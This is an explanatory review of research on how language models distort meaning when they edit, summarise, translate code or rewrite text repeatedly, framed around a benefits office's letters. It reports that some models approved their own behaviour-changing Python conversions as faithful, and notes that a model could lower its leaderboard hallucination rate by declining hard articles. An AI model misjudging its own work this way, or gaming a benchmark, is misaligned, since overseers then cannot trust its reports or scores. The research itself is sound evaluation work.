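### Editing for grammar

A request to correct grammar should leave a model much less to decide than a request for a paraphrase. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested grammar requests, among others, on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each first draft and the student had then revised it, so the researchers could compare a model's revision with the writer's own. They gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the expert's comments, under five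 separate instructions: revise the essay generally, make a "minimal" edit, revise for grammar, complete the essay, and expand it.

The models replaced far more of the wording than the students did. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the word frequencies of two texts differ, and is zero when the frequencies are identical. It was mostly 0.2 to 0.3 between a student's two drafts. It averaged 0.476 for Claude's general revisions and went higher for GPT-5 mini's. The general revisions also contained 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives than the first drafts, while the students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

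To measure changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They reduced the lists to two dimensions and plotted how far each revision moved. The students' revisions moved short distances in different directions, while the models' general revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction.

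Despite its name, the "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so large changes were a reasonable response. The grammar prompt did limit the changes. With one embedding model, grammar revisions by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for their "minimal" edits. With another, grammar revisions moved the essays by about 0.01 without the expert's comments and by 0.03 to 0.04 with them. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the grammar prompt.

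Even so, a grammar revision can change an essay's argument. One student concluded that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar revision changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This alteration reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion, so the sentence no longer makes sense. The same sentence also drops "perhaps", which is a certainty shift, and adds that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

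Embedding distance is poor at detecting such errors because it reflects topic, style and vocabulary together. A formal rewrite that keeps every claim can be far from its source, while swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" may barely change the embedding. Belem and colleagues found that the embeddings of their sources and rewrites stayed close on average even though the rewrites often changed the level of certainty. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count.

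The students' revisions are also a loose standard. The students had an expert's advice and were free to change their arguments, so a faithful grammar edit should change less than they did. The study shows convincingly that models asked to revise an essay will rewrite it, but it offers much weaker evidence about what they do when explicitly told to correct the grammar and change nothing else.

### Summaries that generalise too far

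A summary has to drop details, and the details that go are often the ones that limit a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles that they summarised, all from leading journals. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about the people studied, or about a stated share of them, becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call these statements generics.
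- A result in the past tense moves into the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it added a general claim of safety that the abstract's conclusion did not make.

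Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know which came from models, checked 100 of them. Their agreement, measured by kappa (again 1 for perfect and 0 for chance), ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. That is far better than the agreement about certainty, presumably because the tense of a verb is easier to judge than how confident it sounds. But tense is only a sign of scope. If coffee "did not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat in a trial, a summary that says it "does not" makes a broader claim, but possibly a correct one. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified, but count them anyway because the study tests faithfulness to the text.

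The more recent models summarized 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the share of summaries that introduced a broader conclusion than the abstract had, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination that was not tested.

| Model | Simple request | With accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
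| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

The opposite error, a narrower conclusion than the abstract's, occurred in at most 5% of summaries under either prompt. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, though the Claude models and ChatGPT-4.5 were partial exceptions. All the models tested are now well out of date, so the figures are of little use for ranking today's models.

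A writer can condense a study without overgeneralising. For 100 full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Writers in a university press office might have done worse than these experts, who were writing for other experts.

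*Generics in science communication* (2026) also reports that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, more highly than laypeople or scientists did. A model with that tendency could use a broad generic claim where a careful human writer would hesitate, although rating a sentence and writing one are different tasks.

### Code, where a test can settle the question

Somebody always has to judge whether a prose rewrite changed the meaning, but a researcher can test a rewritten program by running the old and new versions on the same input and comparing the results. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) used this test in *Articulate but Wrong*, where they asked models to convert code from Python 2, an old version of the programming language, to Python 3.

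Python 2 and Python 3 share most of their symbols, but some have different meanings. In Python 2, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so 5/2 gives 2. In Python 3, 5/2 gives 2.5, and getting 2 requires 5//2. A model that copies 5/2 unchanged when translating Python 2 into Python 3 therefore changes what the program does.

Reddy and colleagues wrote 60 short functions in three groups of 20. The first group, a control, ran identically in Python 2 and Python 3 and needed no change. The second used features that Python 3 had renamed or removed, and the third contained traps like the division sign. Eleven models converted each function under three differently worded prompts, for a total of 1,980 runs. A conversion passed if it returned the same value and type as the original.

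Behaviour changed in 7.0% of the control cases, 12.7% of the cases with renamed or removed features and 39.7% of the traps. For arithmetic traps, the rate was 57%. The models tended to fail on the same functions, and on a few of the arithmetic traps at least eight of the eleven models failed under every prompt.

Two of the eleven models, with rates of 38.3% and 28.3%, account for about 40 of the 46 changes in the behaviour of control functions. Six models made no such changes, so the control figure doesn't show that models in general alter code that needs no alteration. Some of the changes may not be rewriting errors, because an answer also counted as a change if the test program could not extract working code from it. With a cruder extraction method, the control rate was about 23%.

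The trap figure of 39.7% also depends on which results count as equal. Dividing 4 by 2 gives the whole number 2 in Python 2 and the decimal number 2.0 in Python 3. If those count as equal, the rate falls to about 26.7%. Counting them as different is defensible because other parts of a program may accept only a whole number.

Reddy and colleagues then gave each model the original function and its own conversion, without disclosing who had written it, and asked whether the behaviour was preserved. Of the 262 conversions that had changed a trap function's behaviour, the models approved 83, or 31.7%. The average conceals a wide spread. Six models caught all of their own errors, while one approved every error it had made and two others approved more than three-quarters of theirs. (A low miss rate is not enough to make a good reviewer, since a model that rejected everything would miss nothing.)

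Some of the failed reviews include the relevant fact. In one, the model correctly wrote that division discards the remainder in Python 2 but not in Python 3, then concluded that the behaviour was the same because the new code used the same division sign.

The models ranged from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to much older and smaller ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models may avoid these particular mistakes. But no function was longer than ten lines, and real programs have many more places where a change could go unnoticed.

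### What instructions and decoding settings can do

Belem and colleagues tested whether changing the prompt would reduce shifts in certainty. On the two science tasks, they added three short instructions one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three in place, the average rate of shifts fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting.

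The first two instructions reduced rises and falls in certainty about equally. Only the third corrected the imbalance, making rises about as common as falls or less common. About 40% of the rewrites still shifted. The office's letters would no longer lean towards certainty overall, but a claimant's single letter could still be too certain or not certain enough.

Broader instructions to be careful sometimes made results worse. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. They wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, just as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but did not test this. Reddy and colleagues found that the code's behaviour changed in about 19% of all runs with a direct instruction to preserve it, 24% with a terse version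 and 32% with a prompt that presented the task as a production contract on which other code depended. They suspect that the last prompt led models to write more elaborate code as a precaution.

Zahraei and colleagues' instruction to stay faithful had similarly mixed effects. Naming the exact property to preserve looks more promising than asking for accuracy in general, though no study has compared the two on the same texts and models. An office would need to measure the effect of a new instruction before relying on it.

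Lowering the temperature is another common remedy, but the evidence for it conflicts. Belem and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature 1, with the least likely tokens excluded. When they switched to greedy decoding, shifts on the science tasks increased by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional shifts were rises. This would make sense if the more confident word is often the most probable one, since random sampling would sometimes have picked the hedge.

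Peters and Chin-Yee found the reverse for scope. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. The two studies used different models and tasks and counted different errors, so both results may hold. A low temperature makes a model's output more repeatable, which is useful for testing, but the model will repeat an error it is likely to make just as reliably.

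### From one rewrite to several

When a model rewrites a text once, any difference between the two versions arose in that step. Researchers can then change the prompt or the model and see whether differences become more or less frequent. The rate also depends on the texts they chose. Belem and colleagues selected half of their radiology sentences for uncertainty, and Reddy and colleagues built a third of their functions as traps. Neither result can be used to predict how many of an office's letters would change. The office would have to run the same kind of test on its own records. These experiments also don't show whether a reader would act differently because of a change.

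The rate of shifts in one rewrite also doesn't predict what happens over several, as in translation chains and long editing workflows. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared every version with the original. For research findings, nearly all the shifts occurred in the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, certainty kept rising with further paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that had become less certain stayed roughly constant.

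In one sequence, the wording changed from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to effusions that "may be present", and then to effusions that "are present". The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the research findings, so repeated paraphrasing had more hedges to remove. Belem and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the difference between the two kinds of text, but did not test it.

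## Experiments on repeated rewriting

Some systems pass a text through several model calls. The benefits office might have one call draft the letter, another simplify it and another translate it. If each call receives the previous draft instead of the record, an error in the first draft becomes part of the next call's source. Researchers study how such errors build up by running chains much longer than an office would use and comparing the text at each stage with the original.

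Checking a chain of ten edits is difficult because somebody has to prepare ten correct versions of every document, one for each stage. A round trip, meaning a transformation followed by its inverse, removes that work because the correct result is the original document.

### How DELEGATE-52 measures loss

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, built a test called DELEGATE-52 from round trips. One of its documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip on the ledger goes like this:

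1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the same model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original and gives a score from 0% to 100%.

A model that made no errors would return the original ledger. If a model leaves a payment out of every file or copies an amount wrongly, the error normally remains after the merge and lowers the score. The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, including any errors, and usually applies a different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. Ten round trips require 20 model calls, which Laban and colleagues refer to as interactions.

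The full test has 310 of these set-ups in 52 fields of work, from crystallography and music notation to recipes. Each has a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and some related documents that the edits don't require. Some natural edits would destroy information, as when reordering a report's sections loses their original order. For these edits, the instructions require the model to save the lost information in a separate file, so that a perfect model could still undo the edit.

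Each field has its own parser, a program that turns the text into structured data for scoring. For a recipe, the ingredient list counts for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. This is close to the strict requirement for the benefit letter, where the wording may change but the values must be recoverable.

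Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a general-purpose measure would have worked as well. They compared the parsers' scores on 9,851 reconstructed documents with word overlap, embeddings and the judgments of language models. GPT-5.4 as a judge agreed most with the parsers, with a rank correlation of 0.63. In about half of the cases, the reconstruction was close to the original in length, so the damage could not be detected from a missing section. In these cases the correlation fell to 0.47, so the judge's ranking explained about 22% of the variance in the parsers' ranking. Every other measure did worse. Embeddings and model judges tended to score damaged documents too highly because they still looked like the originals.

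The comparison treats the parsers as correct, although Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a parser misses errors in any content it doesn't read. A round trip also doesn't show which of the two calls made an error, and a model that did nothing would score 100%. GPT-5.4 reviewed 12,409 individual steps and found that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% of all steps they had done only part, which probably makes the edit easier to undo and the scores slightly too high.

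### How much the models lost

The table gives the average scores of six of the 19 models. The last column shows what each score would have been after ten round trips if every trip had reduced it by the same proportion as the first.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips | Predicted at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
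| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | under 0.1% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. These percentages are weighted scores, so a 25% loss doesn't mean a quarter of the sentences were wrong.

Results varied greatly by field. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after ten round trips. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Reddy and colleagues found many changes in behaviour when models converted old Python code, but they chose functions in which copying a familiar symbol would cause an error, whereas Laban and colleagues' edits mostly reorganise ordinary files.

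Everyday prose fared worse than code, and a benefit letter is more like everyday prose. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, science and engineering documents averaged 97.3% and everyday documents averaged 89.9%. Repetitive documents kept more of their content and documents written mostly in natural language kept less, though neither effect was large.

Individual documents mostly went through several round trips almost undamaged and then lost a lot at once, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure. Such failures accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss and a larger share of every other model's. After ten round trips, 55.2% of GPT-5.4's documents had had at least one critical failure, compared with 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The stronger models therefore did better mainly because they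 had fewer large failures and had them later.

Weaker and stronger models also damaged documents in different ways. In the 38 fields with countable elements, such as ledger entries or ingredients, Laban and colleagues attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By this measure, weak models mostly omitted content, and strong ones mostly altered or added it. However, the method misses a deletion when the model also invents an entry, because the count stays the same. The contrast was smaller when the researchers labelled failures by type instead, with deletion making up 28% to 43% for every model. Omissions are easier to notice than a wrong amount in a ledger with the right number of entries, because they make the document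 shorter.

In most of these runs, the model had to write out the whole document each time. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which let them edit a document without writing it all out. After ten round trips, their scores were 6 points lower on average than without the tools. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with them and 71.5% without. The models needed 8 to 12 tool calls per task and had to process two to five times as much text. Editing by running code would have helped, but they often didn't do it. GPT-5.4 edited by running code in 45% of cases and wrote out the file itself in 49%. GPT-5.2 ran code in 39% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 15% and GPT-4.1 in 10%.

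The researchers acknowledged that this was a basic set-up. After the paper attracted wide attention, Microsoft Research published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026). It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, not a measure of a model's overall ability or of whether users got what they wanted. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, and at less than 1% on average for Python. It also says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and domain-specific tools, which is plausible, but it includes no measurements of such systems.

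All 19 models are older than the leading ones of December 2026. The score after ten round trips rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later, so newer models may well lose much less. However, *DocOps* (July 2026), a benchmark in which agents edit documents in their native file formats, reports that performance still falls substantially when a task requires tracking many dependent steps and preserving the document's structure.

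### Why the damage doesn't compound at a constant rate

If every round trip preserved the same share r of what was left, the score after n round trips would be rⁿ. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one, so after ten it should have kept

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

or 56%. It actually kept 71.5%. The first round trip removed 5.7% of the content, and the tenth removed only 0.8% of what remained.

Part of the explanation is that most documents had fewer than ten edits, so the later round trips reused earlier ones. To test the effect of this repetition, Laban and colleagues applied one edit ten times instead of varying it. On one document from each of 50 fields, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% with a single repeated edit and 66.9% with varied ones. After a first pass, the document seems to reach a form that the model can convert back and forth with little further damage.

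But repeated edits can't be the whole explanation. Every document had at least five edits, so no edit could recur in the first five round trips, yet the loss per trip fell from 5.7% to 3.2% over those trips. Differences between documents would produce this pattern. Suppose that half of the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% on every round trip. The average after one round trip is then 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten it is about 65%, because the documents that lose content have lost most of it by then and the rest are still intact.

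The critical failures fit this account. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure on 13.9% of documents in the first round trip. If that risk had stayed the same, about 78% of documents would have had at least one by the tenth, but only 55.2% did. Among the documents with none in the first nine round trips, only about 4% had one in the tenth, because most of the documents that were likely to fail had already done so.

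Damage may also make a document easier to edit without errors. In a separate test on five fields, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after ten round trips with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with documents of about 10,000, so a document that has lost half its entries might be less prone to further damage. If the entries that an instruction refers to have disappeared, the model may have nothing left to change. Laban and colleagues didn't measure how much each of these causes contributed.

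The loss slows, but none of the four models tested over 50 round trips had levelled off by the end, and GPT-5.4 finished at 58.7%. How much the loss slows depends on the model. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but nearly 16 points apart after ten, so neither the constant-rate calculation nor a short test predicts the result of a long chain.

### Translation chains

Before DELEGATE-52, most work on repeated rewriting used translation, which has a natural inverse in translating back. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. After each return to English, a judge model split the text into small claims and checked each against the original. This catches additions and alterations but not omissions, because it checks only the claims in the new text.

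In one text, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the text into Thai and back. After two round trips, the load was a single stone slab and the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation after the rock hit it and caused an explosion.

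The other language made a large difference. When news articles were translated through Thai, facts disappeared roughly five times as fast as through French, with both Llama and Mistral 7B. German and Dutch gave results much like French, while Vietnamese and Chinese fell in between. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less text in the languages where more facts were lost. Similarity to English could also matter, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

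Mixing languages degraded the texts faster. In the hardest version, each cycle took the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order and then back to English, with a randomly chosen model at each step. After ten cycles (50 translations), the judge found that the original supported only about 5% of the claims. Rephrasing in English alone also degraded texts, even though the prompt asked the model to preserve the full meaning.

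These models had seven to nine billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how well a leading model would translate a letter today. Still, every version of the lorry story is a plausible rewrite of an earlier one, which shows how errors accumulate when each rewrite starts from the last output as if it were accurate.

Changes in tone can accumulate in the same way. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) followed 600 BBC News articles through 12 round-trip translations, using 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs. Hedges became rarer, while evidential markers, which point to the basis of a claim, and factive markers, which present a claim as established, became more common. Together these changes could make a tentative claim read as more certain, although word counts don't show how readers would interpret the text. Belem and colleagues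 found a similar shift in repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences.

The articles also became more formal. Nouns replaced verbs, other constructions replaced active sentences, and passive sentences lost the phrase that names who did something. Similar changes could turn "the office refused your claim" in a letter into "the refusal of the claim", and a claimant who wanted to object could not tell from the letter who made the decision. If the record names the decision-maker, this is an omission under the strict requirement.

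### Convergence on common forms

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from research on human culture, in which people pass a story along a chain. They used language models instead of people and tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were. As the chain went on, the texts moved towards certain states, called attractors. Where a text ended up depended on the model, the instructions and the starting text. If a model has an attractor for tone, a blunt refusal and a gentle one could both drift towards the same register, though the study didn't test official letters.

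*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) treats repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If s(t) is the text after t rewrites, the model draws s(t+1) from probabilities that depend on s(t), the prompt and the decoding settings, so the original text is not used after the first rewrite.

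Four models rephrased single sentences 50 times. With greedy decoding, the chains of rewrites soon began to repeat. Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", which is harmless. Starting from the same sentence, Llama 3.1 8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Both versions drop the "we" and add a story. The addition appeared in the first rewrite and stayed, so a chain that has settled into a cycle can still be unfaithful to its source.

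Random sampling kept the chains producing new sentences. In runs of 500 rewrites with GPT-4o mini, 66% to 76% of the chains still produced at least one new sentence in the last 50 rewrites. Many of these probably meant nearly the same as earlier sentences, because Geng and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a new sentence. With repeated translation, GPT-4o mini also produced many more distinct sentences than Google Translate, a conventional translation service that gives nearly the same output every time for the same input.

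Their analysis includes a standard result with a direct consequence for pipelines. Let X and Y be two probability distributions over texts, and let P hold the probabilities with which one rewrite turns each text into each other text. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution differs from another. Suppose X describes the letters that the office's first call writes for a provisional refusal, and Y those for a final refusal. A further rewrite can leave the two groups as easy to tell apart as before or make them harder to tell apart, but it can't make them easier. If the first call drops the word "provisional", the later calls have no means of knowing that it belongs there. Some might guess it back in, but they would then add it to final refusals too. The same would be true of a human editor who saw only the draft.

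### What reduced the damage

Lower temperatures helped in the translation chains. When Mohamed and colleagues repeatedly translated 30 articles into French and back at a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding produced more shifts in certainty than sampling did. These results could both hold if, at a low temperature, the first rewrite makes the most probable errors and later ones reproduce the same text without further loss. A low temperature would then help over 100 steps but make little difference over two.

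The strictest prompt also reduced the loss in translation. It told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, whereas the standard prompt asked it only to preserve the meaning and context. The test used one small model and 30 articles. In experiments on single rewrites, general instructions to be accurate had mixed effects, so an office would still have to test the strict prompt on its own letters.

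In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% after ten round trips when it was also given related documents that the edits didn't need, and 77.8% without them. The gap was only 0.4 points after one round trip, so a short trial would not have shown most of the benefit of removing them.

Another option is for the model to propose a change and ordinary code to carry it out. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested this on configuration files, which control how software runs. When asked to rewrite a whole file, a frontier model was usually correct, but on a fraction of the tasks it silently dropped a field or changed a neighbouring one. Having the model list edits for a standard tool to apply was no safer. With tolerant settings, the tool applied 96% of the edits but put about one in seven in the wrong place without reporting an error. In Davineni's design, the model names the field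 and its new value, and a program either changes only that field or makes no change. The rest of the file stays the same because the model doesn't rewrite it.

The mathematics of Markov chains suggests another remedy, untested in these studies: give every call the original record along with the previous draft. Later calls would then have the information needed to restore a missing "provisional", but they could still introduce errors of their own, and the draft might conflict with the record.

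### Pipelines with two or three steps

For a short pipeline, the losses after the first few round trips are more relevant than the headline loss of 25%. A single round trip contains two model calls, and after one round trip the three strongest models in DELEGATE-52 had lost 3.2% to 5.8%. The loss slows with repetition, but this makes little difference over so few steps. At a constant rate, GPT-5.4 would have kept 88.9% after two round trips and 83.9% after three, and it kept 89.3% and 85.4%. Multiplying the rates together therefore works quite well for the first few steps. Pipelines also tend to give each call a different job, such as simplifying and then translating, and varied edits were the condition in which losses kept growing.

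In other ways the benchmark is harder than the office's task. To split a ledger into files and merge it again, the model must place every entry correctly, while the letter has only six facts in four sentences. Even the smallest documents in the size test had about 1,000 tokens, many times the length of the letter, and GPT-5.4 lost 2.7% of their content in one round trip. It would probably lose less on the letter, but these tests don't give an exact rate.

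A round trip would also miss additions that leave the record recoverable, such as the promise of payment at 1,600. It may also flag a faithful letter if the call that converts the letter back misreads it. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) examined how well a speaker's position survives when models pass a message on. Positions became more extreme, moved away from neutral or flipped to the opposite side. The researchers also compared the model's readings with people's on a single proposition. In this exploratory comparison, which involved a chain of only two steps, errors seemed to arise both when a model wrote the message and when a model extracted the position from it.

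The critical failures probably matter most to an office in practice. In the first round trip, 6.5% of documents with Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 lost at least 10 points, while many others stayed almost intact. If letters fail in the same way but less often, an office can't conclude much from a few clean trial letters. For example, if one letter in 50 were bad, an office that tested 20 letters would see no failures about two times in three.

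## Benchmarks that score summaries automatically

An office has to check hundreds of letters to reliably find one bad letter in 50, and having people compare texts closely is slow and expensive. Benchmarks avoid most of this work by using a checker, a program or model that judges whether an output is faithful to its source. A checker can score thousands of summaries for little money, but its errors affect the rates it produces.

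### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Many of the rates that people quote for hallucination in summaries come from Vectara, a California company whose software answers questions from a customer's documents. It tests each model in three steps:

1. The model summarizes every article in a fixed, private collection, always with the same prompt.
2. Vectara's checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), gives each summary a score between 0 and 1.
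3. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the model's rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5.

Vectara prompts the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, keep the tone and write at most 20% of the original length. The prompt also includes a sentence for the model to reply with if the text is unusable. These refusals don't count towards the rate, so a model could improve its rate by declining difficult articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarized, and left models below 95% out of its chart of leading models.

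The first version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, from 2023, used about 1,000 articles, mostly short. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) give their median length as about 217 words in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. By August 2025 the leading models had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1%, a difference of about five summaries in 1,000. Chance can move a rate of 1% by about 0.6 points in either direction, so the order of the leading models meant very little.

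In late 2025 Vectara replaced the collection with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on ten subjects including law, medicine and finance. It classed about half of them as highly complex. One example is a page from a technical manual that explains how the voltages on a chip's pins determine its boot order.

At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. All these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

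Vectara has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and recommends both at the end of its post about the new leaderboard. The August 2025 list also included Vectara's own language model, which the company's checker scored at 0.9%. But Vectara's staff also co-wrote the two studies that document the checker's faults in most detail.

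### Why the rates rose

The old and new rates aren't comparable, so the jump from about 1% to more than 10% doesn't mean that models became less faithful. Vectara changed both the articles and the prompt, and apparently the checker too. The old list used HHEM-2.1, while *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co, names HHEM-2.3.

Longer articles would raise the rates even if nothing else had changed. Suppose a summary contains k claims and each has the same independent chance e of being unfaithful. The chance that the summary contains at least one unfaithful claim is

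1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If each claim has a 0.5% chance of being wrong (e = 0.5%), a summary with three claims fails 1.5% of the time and one with 40 claims fails 18% of the time, even though the writer is equally careful in both. Consistent with this, rates in Vectara's own breakdown generally rose with article length. They were also consistently higher for complex articles, which probably do make each claim harder to get right.

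Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* suggests that strong models can do worse than small ones because some of them add helpful information that the source lacks. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, received a two-sentence article about the television show *Weekly Idol* and its two hosts. Its summary called the show South Korean, which is correct but not mentioned in the article.

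Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* reports that R1's hallucination rate was more than three times that of V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. Ofer Mendelevitch, Vectara's head of developer relations, told Semafor that the later training caused the increase, not reasoning itself. That explanation would fit the evidence that preference training rewards padding and makes models less faithful to surprising documents, but it is still a hypothesis. Summary length could also explain part of the difference. A model that uses its full allowance of 20% makes more claims than one that writes two sentences, and the leaderboard reports average length but doesn't adjust the rate for it.

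The benefit letter's strict requirement makes "South Korean" an addition, so the checker is right to count it. A reader who only wants to avoid false statements would rank the models differently.

### Two ways to check a summary

HHEM is an entailment classifier. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes an early version built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Its developers trained it first on pairs of sentences labelled for entailment, then on summaries labelled for consistency. The classifier reads the source and the output together and returns one probability. Given the record's "A review is possible within 30 days" and the letter's "We will review it within 30 days", it might return 0.2 (an invented figure), and the letter would fail.

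The second method splits the output into claims and checks them one by one. Tamber and colleagues show a summary by the model Grok-3 of a news story about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. A splitter could extract these three claims from it:

| Claim in the summary | What the article has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The plant makes paraxylene | The same | Supported |
| Paraxylene is carcinogenic | It is "reportedly carcinogenic" | Certainty shift |
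| The plant moved from Xiamen | The plan was to build it in Xiamen, but protests led officials to choose another site | Alteration |

Splitting a summary into claims and checking each one locates the errors, which a single probability for the whole summary doesn't do. But another model usually does the splitting, so the check itself involves rephrasing. Tamber and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, which often shifted the level of certainty in Belem and colleagues' tests. If the splitter drops a "may", the checker checks a claim the summary didn't make. Splitting can also lose the connections between claims. A letter that wrongly gives low income as the reason for a refusal could pass because "the office refused the claim" and "the income is below the minimum" are each correct.

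### How well checkers do on difficult cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the checkers on summaries that were hard to judge. Its passages came from the old leaderboard. Earlier researchers had written some of them as traps, for example by mixing facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Ten models from eight families had summarized each passage. Bao and colleagues ran five checkers on the summaries, including GPT-4o and an open version of HHEM, and kept the passages on which the checkers disagreed most often.

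Eleven annotators then marked every doubtful span in the summaries, with at least two people on each summary. Most were specialists in hallucination detection. They could choose from three labels:

- *Unwanted* meant a clear hallucination that contradicts the passage or that neither the passage nor general knowledge supports.
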